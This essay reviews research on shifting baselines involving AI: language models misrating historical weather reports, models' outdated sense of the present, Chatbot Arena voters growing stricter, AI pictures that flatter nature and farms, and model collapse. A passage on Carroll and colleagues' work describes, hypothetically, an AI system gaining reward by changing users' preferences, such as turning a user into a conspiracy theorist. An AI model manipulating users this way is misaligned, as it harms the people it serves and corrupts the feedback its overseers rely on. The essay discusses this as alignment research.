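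The six models could therefore have recognized the period of a report and added what they had learned about it. Early modern Europe is known for harsh winters and recent decades for warmth. If the models added those expectations to a score that is supposed to be relative to a local baseline, they would rate old reports too cold and recent ones too warm. Creanga and Dinu accept that a model could produce the same pattern by inferring the period correctly and applying a reasonable expectation. They think the test with dates removed is evidence against this explanation, but it is evidence only against models getting the period from written years.

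Models also tend to exaggerate how the past differed from the present. Underwood and colleagues found that even recent models did this when imitating nineteenth-century prose, adding "thee" and "thou" where they didn't belong and making women too pious. Overestimating how cold the past was would be a similar mistake.

This explanation doesn't fit everything either. If the models were adding warmth in line with actual changes in the climate, their warm bias should have been greatest after 1950, but it fell in all six. The largest rise in every model came between the eighteenth century and 1800–1849. Gemini's bias barely moved for three centuries and then rose by about 0.7 points. Each average of 60 quotations is uncertain by roughly a quarter of a point, so this could partly be chance. But modern global warming gives no reason to expect a jump around 1800. A change in who wrote the reports,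 or what they wrote about, seems at least as likely an explanation.

### Changes in the sample and in the meaning of words

More than half the quotations come from after 1900, a period for which Creanga and Dinu did not balance cold and warm months. An unbalanced sample alone can create a bias. Suppose a model's answer is always 30% of the true score. In a balanced sample, its errors on cold and warm months cancel. But if the true scores average −1, its answers average −0.3 and its bias is +0.7, even though it shrinks every score by the same proportion.

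Creanga and Dinu tried to allow for this by looking at cold, normal and warm months separately. Gemini's slope among cold months alone suggests the imbalance is not the whole explanation. But a "cold" month can be anything from −1 to −3, so a larger share of very cold months after 1900 would have a similar effect. The jump around 1800 is harder to explain as a sampling effect because the samples on both sides are balanced.

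Weather words may also have changed meaning. A "severe frost" in 1550 was not necessarily the same as one in 1950, and Creanga and Dinu suggest checking for this. If writers grew used to the climate around them, as Twitter users seem to do within a few years, a writer in a cold century would have described a fairly cold winter as ordinary. A model that took this literally would score that winter as warmer than it was against a fixed baseline. This would produce a warm bias in the early centuries, and since the researchers found the opposite, it would make the slope more puzzling.

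No human readers took the same test. Creanga and Dinu propose testing people as future work, because they might show the same drift. If readers of German who saw only these passages also gave warmer scores to later reports, the cause could be the contents of the reports or a human habit that the models learned.

### When training and text disagree

Creanga and Dinu connect the slope to research on knowledge conflicts, which arise when a passage contradicts what a model learned in training. They report that Shayne Longpre and colleagues showed in 2021 that question-answering models relied too heavily on learned facts even when the passage gave a different answer. In 2025 Khurram Yamin and colleagues found that models asked to reason from explicitly false premises almost always fell back on what they had learned. This tendency isn't fixed, since Ella Neeman and colleagues trained models to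 give separate answers, one from the passage and one from learned facts.

The comparison with weather reports is rather loose, because a report of a cold January does not contradict the world's warming since then. The winter of 1941–42 was notoriously cold in Europe, so if the date was visible, knowledge from training should have improved Gemini's answer about the ice jam. Its error on that report looks more like a failure to use that knowledge.

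Other experiments give mixed evidence on how far a stated period changes a model's answers. Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 questions with a description of the historical writer it was supposed to imitate, then repeated the test with the descriptions swapped. Its scores fell by 6 to 14 points out of 100, and fell most on tasks that required it to write a passage, which shows that the model was using the descriptions.

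But when Underwood and colleagues measured the probabilities that models assigned to prewritten answers, models trained mainly on modern text could do worse than random guessing. They gave higher probabilities to answers in modern wording than to authentic ones. This is a fairly direct example of training outweighing the stated context, although it concerns style rather than weather.

Swapping the dates of weather reports would test Creanga and Dinu's idea better than deleting them. A researcher could label the same report 1650 in one run and 1950 in another. If the answers rose with the later label, the models would be applying assumptions about the period. If the answers stayed the same, the cause would have to be elsewhere in the text. This test could still miss an effect, because a date may change only some of a model's behavior. Van Adrichem and colleagues, for example, could change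 the year that models stated but hardly changed their verb tenses.

### Which year counts as the present

To assume the present day, a model also needs some idea of when that is. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, found that models' factual knowledge was typically a few years older than their training cutoff. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, such as who holds a title, that each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They asked the questions without giving a date and checked which year's answers the models' replies matched best.

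The largest version of Meta's LLaMA 2 was trained on data up to September 2022, but its answers best matched the correct ones for 2019. Zhao and colleagues scored the answers by how many words they shared with the correct ones. The model scored 17.2 out of 100 against the correct answers for 2022, and 55.9 when the correct answer for any of 24 years was accepted. Accepting more answers makes a match easier, but the gap still suggests that the model had learned many answers without learning which one was current.

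The model already had much of the newer knowledge. Stating the year and giving five up-to-date examples raised the 2022 score to 27.4, and fine-tuning on answers for 2022 raised it to 27.9. Zhao and colleagues could also shift the model's answers back to 2010, which made its score for that year up to 2.8 times as high. Fine-tuning on an ordinary set of questions, with no date deliberately chosen, shifted its answers towards 2017, probably because much of the information in that set came from around then.

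Zhao and colleagues suspect that the lag arises because the training text doesn't yet contain enough about recent facts. People go on writing about an event for years, so at any cutoff there is more text about the situation three years earlier than about the current situation. AI weather models are also biased towards the past, but by 15 to 20 years.

A newer test shows that the lag depends on how researchers measure it. Van Adrichem and colleagues had two versions of OLMo 2, with a December 2023 cutoff, complete sentences about the current year. Before fine-tuning, the models filled in years that averaged between 2011 and 2016, even though the verb tenses they used put the present at 2023 or 2024. After fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses, both models gave 2023. When the researchers removed all years from those examples, the smaller model gave 2021, and when they shifted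 the years, its answer moved by the same amount.

The same models' answers implied yet another present date when the questions were about facts. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested them on 18 facts that change regularly, such as the most recent host of the Olympics. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff only 4% of the time, and an older but once-correct answer 81% of the time. After fine-tuning, they gave the current answer 25% of the time and declined to answer 54% of the time. A language model can therefore treat 2023 as the present in its grammar while giving facts from considerably earlier, and it isn't obvious which of the two dates would affect how it reads a weather report.

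For reports from 1600, a difference of ten years in the model's present hardly matters. How models relate distant years to one another may matter more. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. The larger models' ratings generally fitted a scale on which distances shrink with remoteness from a reference year near the present:

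distance between years i and j = |log|R − i| − log|R − j||

This version of the formula applies to two years on the same side of the reference year R, which Li and colleagues set at 2025. It places 1550 and 1650 only about a fifth as far apart as 1950 and 2000, although twice as many years separate them. If the same scale applied to how models read weather reports, their bias would change little in the early centuries and most in the last one. The bias did change little before 1700 in most of the models, but the jump around 1800 and the fall after 1950 don't fit this pattern.

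### How little of the text is old

Web text is overwhelmingly recent. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated that 92% of the pages in C4, a widely used web dataset, dated from 2011–2019, with a long tail of older ones. It based this estimate on when the Internet Archive first recorded a sample of a million addresses. The method is imperfect because the archive had records for only about 65% of the addresses and sometimes found a page months after it appeared.

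Later collections cover a longer period but still begin recently. *TiC-LM* (2025) contains 2.9 trillion tokens from 114 web crawls between May 2013 and July 2024. The content of such crawls changes a good deal even in that time. Thomas and colleagues mapped documents to points in a space where similar texts lie close together, then measured how far the center of each year's documents had moved since 2013. The center of a single collection moved about as far as two separately assembled collections are from each other.

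Models trained on recent text can still know less about recent events than about older ones. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that models answered historical and timeless French trivia questions best and did worse on questions about the 2000s to 2020s, although the drop was smaller for several larger models. The recent questions were often about news and popular culture, which training text may cover unevenly. Historical trivia also tends to be about famous events that people have written about many times, unlike the weather in an ordinary month of 1650.

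Scanned books add older text, but very little of it comes from before 1800. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a collection from Harvard's libraries, lists 470,468 volumes from the nineteenth century, 13,232 from the eighteenth and only 751 from the seventeenth. Volumes from before 1800 make up less than 2% of those it lists by century. If the six models' training text is similarly distributed across the centuries, it contains far less of the language of the early weather reports than of the later ones.

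This could contribute to the jump in bias around 1800. Creanga and Dinu acknowledge that the older reports are harder to understand because they have denser archaic spelling and some Latin, and that they cannot easily separate the effect of the language from that of a mistaken assumption about the climate. A model that interprets only part of a report from 1650 correctly may base its answer on the few words it recognizes, and if those are "frost" and "snow", the answer will be too cold. Repeating the test with the old reports translated into modern German would show how much of the early cold bias comes from the language.

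## Chatbot users whose standards moved while the models stood still

Language models can also learn what is acceptable from the people who rate their answers, and those people's standards can change within months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured such a change on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a request, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes that one answer is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

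Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes they are right, because companies can change the model behind a product name. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only votes on fixed models, which were either dated versions that companies publish as unchanging or models whose weights anyone can download. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast from May 2023 to August 2024.

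Voters became steadily harsher. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose for all fourteen pairs, and the overall share went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

The direction of the change is more certain than its size over the whole period. Most of the votes (92%) date from 2024, and Arena typically showed a pair of models for only about two months, so the long trend comes from many short, overlapping series. Among the few pairs that stayed on the site for at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

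### A threshold model of a vote

Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple model. The voter sees two answers of quality q₁ and q₂ and has a threshold r, the lowest quality that he or she will accept. The voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls short:

"both are bad" if max(q₁, q₂) < r

Suppose two answers are worth 6 and 4 out of 10. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the first answer, while a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both. The first answer is still better, so a higher threshold can change the absolute judgment without changing the relative one.

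The votes fit a rise in users' standards fairly well. Over seven and a half months of 2024, the stronger model of a pair won about two-thirds of the votes that picked a winner. That share showed no trend, and the margin of error allows for a change of at most 1.9 points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The ranking was less stable in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, which had few votes and few models.

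Voters may reject more answers because their threshold has risen, or because they examine the answers more closely and notice more faults, which lowers the quality they perceive. Chen and colleagues call a voter pickier in either case, because the two can't be told apart from the votes alone. The answers could also have become worse for reasons unrelated to the voters, such as harder requests or a change in how the site ran the models. The researchers repeated their analysis on narrower sets of votes to test these explanations.

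| Votes included | Rise in "both are bad" votes, points a month |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Easy, single-turn requests in English | 1.30 |
| Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Only models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Same voter, over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter and same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

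The most plausible rival explanation is that people who have learned what chatbots can do set them harder tasks. The public log contains no text of requests or answers, but it records each request's language, length and several signs of difficulty. Adjusting for these lowered the trend only to 1.57 points a month. However, the recorded features explained just 2% of the variation in votes, so something important could be missing. Chen and colleagues calculated that if the unrecorded features mattered as much as the recorded ones, the full set would have to explain 23% of the variation to cancel the trend, which seems a lot for a single yes-or-no vote.

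Changes to the website don't explain the trend either. The trend remained positive within the periods between changes, at 1.03 to 2.61 points a month. Rejections jumped in the log's last week, when traffic surged, but the trend is still 1.56 points a month without that week.

### The same voters and the newcomers

A product's ratings can fall without anyone's standards changing, because early users may be enthusiasts and later ones sceptics. Chen and colleagues tested for this by comparing voters with themselves. They followed 24,508 voters over at least a month and found that these voters' rejections rose about as fast as everyone's. The strictest comparison, of the same voter judging the same pair at different times, showed a larger rise, but this estimate was much less certain because it used only 11,642 votes.

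Newcomers were harsher too. Voters who arrived in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject a given pair on their first recorded vote than those who arrived in May 2023. Pauly's young scientists also started their careers with a different baseline from their predecessors', but a lower one.

The log identifies voters by network address, which weakens both tests. Everyone in an office may share one address, so a demanding new colleague could look like an old voter who has become pickier. One person may also vote from several addresses, so some "first" votes probably came from experienced users. Returning voters are also unusual. Those followed for a month made up 6% of the addresses but cast 29% of the votes, and Arena attracts people who enjoy comparing AI systems.

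### Unchanged models as a fixed baseline

Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes, 17 had a significant rise in rejections, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. Someone who tracked each model separately would have concluded that most of them were deteriorating. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated how much harsher votes had become each month on pairs that did not include it, and subtracted that amount. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month.

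For example, if rejections of one model rise by five points while rejections of all other unchanged models rise by four, only one point needs an explanation specific to that model. The method serves as a fixed baseline for the judges, as the years 1961–1990 do for the climate. However, it subtracts anything that affects all models alike. If every visitor had started asking harder questions, the correction would have removed that effect too, so its success does not prove that the voters' standards changed.

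Chen and colleagues suggest publishing one measure with a fixed standard and another with the current one, much as the WMO keeps two climate baselines. They don't recommend always removing the drift, because if people's needs have grown, an answer that was good enough in 2023 may really be inadequate now.

### Judging against recent experience

Chen and colleagues favor adaptation-level theory as the explanation, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964. People judge a thing against a reference level formed from similar things they have experienced. As those improve, the level rises and an unchanged thing seems worse. A chatbot user's reference level would come from all the chatbots they have tried, including ones they used outside Arena.

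If users' standards reflect long experience with chatbots, one more encounter should barely change them. People did not become harsher judges right after using a strong model, which the researchers could check because Arena chose which models each visitor saw.

Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell called the overall result a hedonic treadmill in 1971, because improvements raise people's expectations and leave their satisfaction about where it was. A moving baseline can therefore hide steady improvement as well as steady decline. Arena looks very similar. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all comparisons in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

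But the study did not measure what other AI its voters had used. The average quality of the models on Arena rose almost exactly in step with time, so the data cannot separate the effect of better models from the effect of anything else that changed over those months. For example, the novelty of talking to a computer may have worn off.

### Would standards fall in a declining world?

Users' standards on Arena rose, probably because the products improved. In shifting baseline syndrome, standards fall as something gets worse. Adaptation-level theory also predicts such a fall, but Arena provides no evidence of one because the models never declined. The fisher surveys are much better evidence that people's standards can fall, although they concern fish rather than chatbot answers.

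People may adapt more slowly to losses than to gains. Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (*Reference Point Adaptation*, 2007) asked students to imagine that a stock they had bought for $30 had risen to $36, and to name the next price that would make them just as happy again. The average answer was $40.24, which implies their reference point had moved up by $4.24 of the $6 gain. Other students imagined a fall to $24 and named the next price that would make them just as sad again. Their answers implied that their reference point had moved down by only $2.51.

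Slower adaptation would still let a long decline pass unnoticed. The formula for an exponentially weighted baseline, gap = d/a, shows why. The students' reference points covered 71% of the distance after a gain and 42% after a loss. If people adjusted by those fractions every year, the gap between their expectations and reality would settle at 1.4 years' worth of change when things improved and 2.4 years' worth when they declined. Both gaps are small beside a decline that lasts fifty years. (The students answered a hypothetical question about one month, so the percentages are only illustrative.)

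People hardly adapt to some losses. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used records of almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor and showed little sign of recovering while they remained poor. According to *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, long-run studies of widowhood, divorce and unemployment also challenged the idea that people can adapt to anything.

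Poverty differs from the loss of fish in ways that probably matter. A poor person in Germany can see other people who are better off and feels the shortage every day. When a whole coast loses its groupers, nobody nearby still has them, and a young fisher has no richer past of his own to compare with the present. The lack of adaptation to poverty within one person's life is therefore fairly weak evidence against a shift in standards between generations.

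### Rare things and wider concepts

Some laboratory experiments seem at first to contradict the idea that standards fall in a declining world. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, even when they were warned or offered money to be consistent. In similar experiments, people were more likely to see neutral faces as threatening once threatening faces became rare, and more likely to reject borderline research proposals once clearly unethical ones became rare.

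Levari and colleagues suggest that people may fail to notice progress because, as violence becomes rarer, they count milder acts as violence. This matches Arena, where truly bad answers presumably became rarer and voters applied the word "bad" more widely.

In a declining environment, the finding predicts that people will widen "healthy" to include somewhat damaged reefs as healthy ones become rare, and narrow "damaged" as damaged reefs become common. Both changes lower the standard. Levari and colleagues observed such narrowing when they made blue dots more common instead of rarer. Their experiments therefore support the extrapolation from Arena, though they lasted for hundreds of quick judgments rather than decades.

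The effect also depends on whether people learn the right answer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment with 51 people. Without feedback, participants widened their definition of "blue", as before. When the computer told them after each dot whether they were right, they overcorrected and narrowed it. Lyu and colleagues propose that people without feedback notice how rarely they say "blue" and loosen their standard, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and tighten it.

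Arena voters could have been keeping to their usual rate of "both are bad" votes in the same way, which would also explain why the overall rate hardly changed. But later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones, and they had no previous votes of their own to match.

A neural network may not share this human tendency. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small one on a similar task, in which one category became rare, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*. On test data with few examples of that category, the network recognized only 61% of them, but it recognized nearly all examples of the common category. Like most systems trained to make few errors, it favored the common answer when in doubt. If damaged reefs were the common category, such a network would call too many borderline reefs damaged, which is the opposite of a shifted baseline. But Albrecht and Spektor generated the correct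 labels from a fixed rule. A network trained on labels from people whose idea of "healthy" had widened would learn that shift too.

### An assistant trained on approval

Suppose a river has half the fish it once had. One answer calls it healthy, while another calls it badly depleted and proposes restoring it. If most raters have come to accept the river as it is and prefer the first answer, preference training does not reward the system for calling it depleted.

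The stable rankings on Arena only partly remove this danger. They offer some reassurance about choices between two answers, which preference training relies on heavily, but Chen and colleagues point out that training data also contain absolute judgments of whether an answer is acceptable, and that labels from different years then mix different standards. Even a choice between two answers can depend on an absolute belief about the world. A rater who thinks that half the fish is normal will find the second answer alarmist, however carefully they compare the two. Arena's voters mostly judged how good the answers were, so their consistency is little evidence of what raters would do when the condition of a river is in dispute.

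Before AI, philosophers and economists discussed a similar problem called adaptive preferences, which people form in response to their circumstances, typically by wanting less when they can get less. Jon Elster compared them to the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* recounts Elster's charge that such preferences are not autonomous, since the fox did not choose to dislike grapes for any reason of his own.

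Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum object for a different reason. If deprived people have learned to be content, a government that measures only their satisfaction will see no problem to solve. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* lists this as a common reason for rejecting happiness as the measure of wellbeing. Sen and Nussbaum look instead at capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, and proposes a list of central capabilities that every person should have. The list doesn't get shorter when people expect less, so it acts as a fixed baseline.

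*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) applies the argument to AI, warning against designing it to follow the preferences people reveal through their behavior. People may want less because they have adapted to their situation and wrongly believe they cannot hope for more.

A young fisher's shifted baseline differs somewhat from Elster's case. The fox knows about the grapes and talks himself out of wanting them, while the fisher may never have heard that groupers were common. The fisher mainly lacks information, which is easier to supply than a change of heart. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that adaptation can be good or bad depending on the details. Accepting the loss may be the only sensible response when a species is extinct, but when fish would return if people stopped overfishing, acceptance helps make the loss permanent.

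### Which of a person's preferences should count

If current preferences are unreliable, a developer might train a system to serve different ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the options. In its opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either break its earlier promise or overrule her present wishes.

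Carroll and colleagues represent a person's preferences at time t by θₜ, and write R(θ, t) for how someone with preferences θ would score what happens at time t. (This is a simplified version of their notation.) A system that always serves current preferences maximizes

R(θ₀, 0) + R(θ₁, 1) + R(θ₂, 2) + …

A system can score each step by the user's preferences at that step, θₜ, or by the user's original preferences, θ₀. The choice matters because the system's own actions can change those preferences. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He originally scores this at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximizes the sum of scores under θₜ will convert him. Similarly, a system trained to maximize long-run satisfaction could gain by persuading a resident who wants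 all the old fish back to be content with the present river, because that resident is hard to satisfy and a contented one requires no work.

The table gives the eight options that Carroll and colleagues compare. None works in every case.

| Preferences that the system serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
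| Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Those the person had at the start | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their views |
| Current ones, provided that the AI does not alter how they develop | Often permits the AI to do almost nothing |
| Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and can still reward clickbait |
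| One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All sets the person could come to have, each of which must rate the AI at least as good as no AI | Often permits the AI to do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues worry mostly about AI that changes people's preferences, but baselines were shifting long before AI, which makes some of the options less attractive than they look. Serving the preferences people would have had without AI protects Bob from the conspiracy theories, but it would also mean accepting each decline in a whole society's standards. Serving a person's original preferences would help an old fisher who remembers the groupers and has stopped expecting them, but not his grandson, whose original preferences already take their absence for granted.

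*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one person to whole populations, whose values may change between generations or after a sudden change in the environment. It notes that personalized assistants target the user's current preferences and so do not account for changes in the user or society.

### Overruling people or informing them

*Position*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that developers should not align AI with people's combined preferences at all, because even coherent and locally legitimate preferences frequently lead societies towards collapse. For a depleted river, this could mean an AI system that presses for restoration whether or not the residents want it.

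That would treat adults as unable to judge their own interests. The residents may know exactly what the river used to be like and still prefer the farms and cheap electricity that replaced it. Alice may have decided that one hamburger is worth it. The designers could also be wrong about the past, because old people's memories exaggerate it or because the designers picked an arbitrary year as the baseline. A company that overrules millions of users on such grounds has a lot of power and little accountability.

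Still, following current preferences isn't neutral either. It favors whatever state of the river people grew up with and gives no weight to those who will inherit the river.

A middle position is to have the system tell people about the past and leave the decision to them. Asked for a restoration target, it could say how many fish species the river had fifty years ago and how many it has now, then help with whichever target the residents choose. This suits a shifted baseline particularly well because the problem is largely missing information. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied how people's judgments about allocating kidneys change over time. It similarly suggests that, depending on the context, an AI should follow the preferences people have after considering all the information in front of them, rather than their less considered ones.

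Informing people still influences them. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, a system influences someone whenever that person's preferences develop differently than they would have without it, so a history lesson counts. The system must also choose a starting year and a way of presenting the record, and the frozen-lake experiments showed that presentation alone can change how serious a trend seems. Showing several periods and saying why each might matter would reduce this problem but make the response longer. Some people may also reject the information, particularly if Kahn is right that baselines formed in childhood are hard to change.

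Ordinary preference training could undo the arrangement, because raters who are content with the river may mark down an answer that includes history they did not ask for. A developer would have to instruct raters to reward relevant history even when they find it unwelcome. The developer could also use a method that Chen and colleagues recommend in the Arena study, which is to save pairs of requests and answers as a stricter reference than unchanged models. Every few years, new raters would judge the same saved answers about depleted rivers. If they approved more and more of the answers that called the rivers healthy, the developer would know that standards were falling. The test could not detect a shift that happened before the first ratings.

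## AI pictures of nature and the data that later models learn from

AI output can affect what people consider normal and what later models present as normal. People look at AI pictures and read AI text, and some of this material ends up in the training data for new models. If it misrepresents nature, both people and new models can learn the error.

### Pictures of a rewilded Britain

Rewilding means restoring large areas of land by letting natural processes take over, often with the return of lost species. In *Digital nature in the AI era*, Wartmann and Cary (2026) examined 4,667 images from the websites and Instagram accounts of nine British rewilding organizations. They also asked four chatbots (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and DeepAI) for one picture of what rewilding looks like in Scotland and one for England, eight in total.

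The organizations' pictures mostly showed scenic views and popular animals such as red squirrels, beavers, ponies and butterflies. Wartmann and Cary found one picture of a snake and one of a slowworm. Thorny scrub was rare, and so were carcasses, although several of the organizations manage deer. The people in the pictures were mainly visitors, volunteers, scientists, schoolchildren and landowners, and rarely residents at home.

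The chatbots' pictures were similar but even tidier. They showed foxes, ponies and antlered deer among flowers and winding rivers. Some were in golden light, and two showed hints of scrub. None contained a person, path, fence or building, and none showed predation, death or decay.

Eight pictures is a very small sample. Even if the chatbots included people in 30% of such pictures, there would be a 6% chance (0.7⁸) that none of the eight showed anyone. Wartmann and Cary used only simple requests, and they acknowledge that more specific landscape terms might have changed the results. For example, an ecologist who asked for dead wood and a deer carcass might well have got a picture with both.

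Wartmann and Cary argue that conservation organizations are teaching AI models this narrow view of nature, but they did not trace any model's training data. The models could have learned the same style from tourist photographs or calendars. When the researchers asked ChatGPT why its English picture had no people, it answered that rewilding images usually focus on landscapes and wildlife. This is plausible, but a chatbot's explanation of its own output is weak evidence of what caused it.

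### Farms that look like the past

A larger study found one cause of flattering pictures that had little to do with what the image model had learned. In *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025) tested DALL-E 3, an image generator OpenAI built into ChatGPT. They made 100 pictures for each of 48 requests about dairy and pig farms, or 4,800 in all. A language model classified the pictures by whether the animals were outdoors or only indoors. Sheng then checked every classification and corrected 4.8% of them.

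In industrialized countries, most farm animals live indoors. But when the researchers asked for "A dairy farm", all the pictures showed cows on pasture, and 99% of the pig farm pictures showed pigs outdoors. When they asked for the reality of what most farms look like, 94% of the dairy farm pictures and 91% of the pig farm pictures still showed outdoor scenes.

The main cause was a step that most users never see. Before DALL-E 3 draws anything, the language model GPT-4 rewrites the user's request in more detail, and here it added green fields and blue skies. The researchers could usually prevent this by adding a sentence that told the system to use their words as they were. Then 60% of the dairy pictures and 96% of the pig pictures showed animals only indoors. (The added sentence did not stop the rewriting when they asked for reality.)

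Without the rewriting, the pictures also varied by country in roughly the right way:

| Farms and what the pictures showed | "A farm in [country]" | "A typical farm in [country]" | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dairy, cows on pasture | 4% | 10% | under 3% |
| German dairy, cows on pasture | 6% | 15% | 5% (projection for 2025) |
| New Zealand dairy, cows on pasture | 29% | 57% | 99% |
| US pigs, only indoors | 95% | 89% | 98–99% |
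| Spanish pigs, only indoors | 84% | 75% | 95% |
| Australian pigs, only indoors | 76% | 65% | about 90% |

DALL-E 3 had therefore learned a good deal about modern farming, but GPT-4's rewriting of the requests hid this. New Zealand is the exception. Its cows do graze outdoors, so the rewritten requests gave the more accurate pictures. OpenAI introduced the rewriting partly to reduce bias in pictures of people. It has not published its full instructions to GPT-4, so nobody outside the company can say why the fields appeared.

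Even the indoor pictures were flattering. The animals were clean and healthy, and the pigs had curly tails, which farmers commonly remove. DALL-E 3 dates from 2023, and newer generators may behave differently. But the chatbot pictures of rewilding that Wartmann and Cary made in August 2025 suggest that some form of the preference for pretty scenes remains.

### Why a flattering picture is a different error

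Someone who believes these pictures does not accept a depleted environment as normal. They think that the environment is in better condition than it is. Either mistake can hide a loss, because the loss that people perceive is a difference:

perceived loss = what they think is normal − what they think exists now

If a river once had 100 salmon and now has 40, someone with a shifted baseline thinks 40 is normal and sees no loss. Someone misled by pictures may know 100 is normal but believe the river still has 100. Old catch records would correct the first mistake, and a current fish count would correct the second. Pictures of healthy rivers could even help keep people's standards high, if viewers know the pictures don't show today's rivers.

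One of the Scottish pictures may come closer to showing a shifted baseline. Wartmann and Cary cite the overgrazed Highlands as an example of damaged land that people find beautiful, and one chatbot's picture of a rewilded Scotland shows a herd of deer grazing in a river valley. If the model has learned that heavily grazed land looks natural, its picture shows some of the damage as recovery. But one picture is not enough to establish this, and a healthy valley would also have some deer.

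### What viewers come to believe

Ecologists were concerned about AI pictures before these studies appeared. In a viewpoint on generative AI images and video, Rillig, Mansour and colleagues (2024) worried mainly about deliberate deception. In one of their examples, a faked video shows a respected conservationist saying that there is no biodiversity crisis. Such a video would make people think nature is in better condition than it is, as a flattering picture might. The viewpoint presented no data and did not discuss shifting baselines.

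The environmental philosopher Feltrin (2026) writes in *When images outnumber encounters* that coral reefs in AI pictures are never bleached and forests have no dead wood or insects. Pictures of forests that always look lush may make damage to real ones seem less urgent. Feltrin argues this rather than measuring it.

There is very little evidence that AI pictures change what people believe about how many animals or healthy reefs remain. The zoologist José Guerrero-Casado and colleagues have warned that realistic AI videos distort people's understanding of wildlife, but the examples in PetaPixel's *Study Finds AI Wildlife Videos Creates a Disconnect Between People and Animals* (2025) are mostly about behavior, such as predators playing with their prey. Mongabay's *Wildlife attacks and strange animal behavior* (2026) mentions a fake lion sighting in Djibouti, which could mislead people about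 where lions live, but a report that a picture circulated doesn't show how many people believed it.

Feltrin cites experiments in which viewers often judged AI pictures to be as natural as photographs, even when measurable ecological features differed. Viewers could therefore be deceived, but the experiments don't show that anyone's estimate of abundance changed. A direct test would be to show some people AI pictures of reefs and others a representative set of photographs, then ask both groups what share of the world's reefs have bleached.

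### How rare things disappear from training data

AI pictures of nature can change what later models learn. For example, someone asks an image generator for a picture of a forest, and it produces a typical one without dead wood. They post it online, where a program collects it as training data. The next model learns from a collection in which dead wood is slightly rarer, so it draws dead wood less often, and its pictures join the collection in turn.

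AI pictures can become more generic even without retraining. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes an experiment in which Arend Hintze and colleagues had one AI model draw a picture, another describe it, and the first draw a new picture from the description, over and over. Whatever the starting request, the pictures soon converged on a few familiar subjects, including pastoral landscapes. Hintze attributed much of this to the training pictures, which show what people like to photograph (Scimex, *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*).

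When models learn from the output of earlier models, the loss can become permanent. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Models first lose rare cases. By the late stage, their output varies little and bears little resemblance to the original data.

Chance alone can make a rare animal disappear from the training data. Suppose that one reef photograph in 1,000 shows a giant grouper, and that a model has learned this proportion exactly. If the model produces 1,000 pictures, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains a grouper (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A new model trained only on those pictures would have no examples of one to learn from, and neither would its successors. If the cycle continued forever with samples of the same size, only one kind of picture would survive, and the chance that it would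 be the grouper is its original share, one in 1,000.

Later models therefore tend to lose whatever is rare in the data. If photographers avoid dead wood, later models will draw forests with less of it. In text, descriptions of how abundant wildlife was centuries ago may be rare, since so little training text comes from before 1800. If those descriptions faded, later models would learn mainly about the depleted sea, which would be a true shifted baseline. This is still a prediction, because the main experiments on model collapse used encyclopedia articles, children's stories and pictures of faces.

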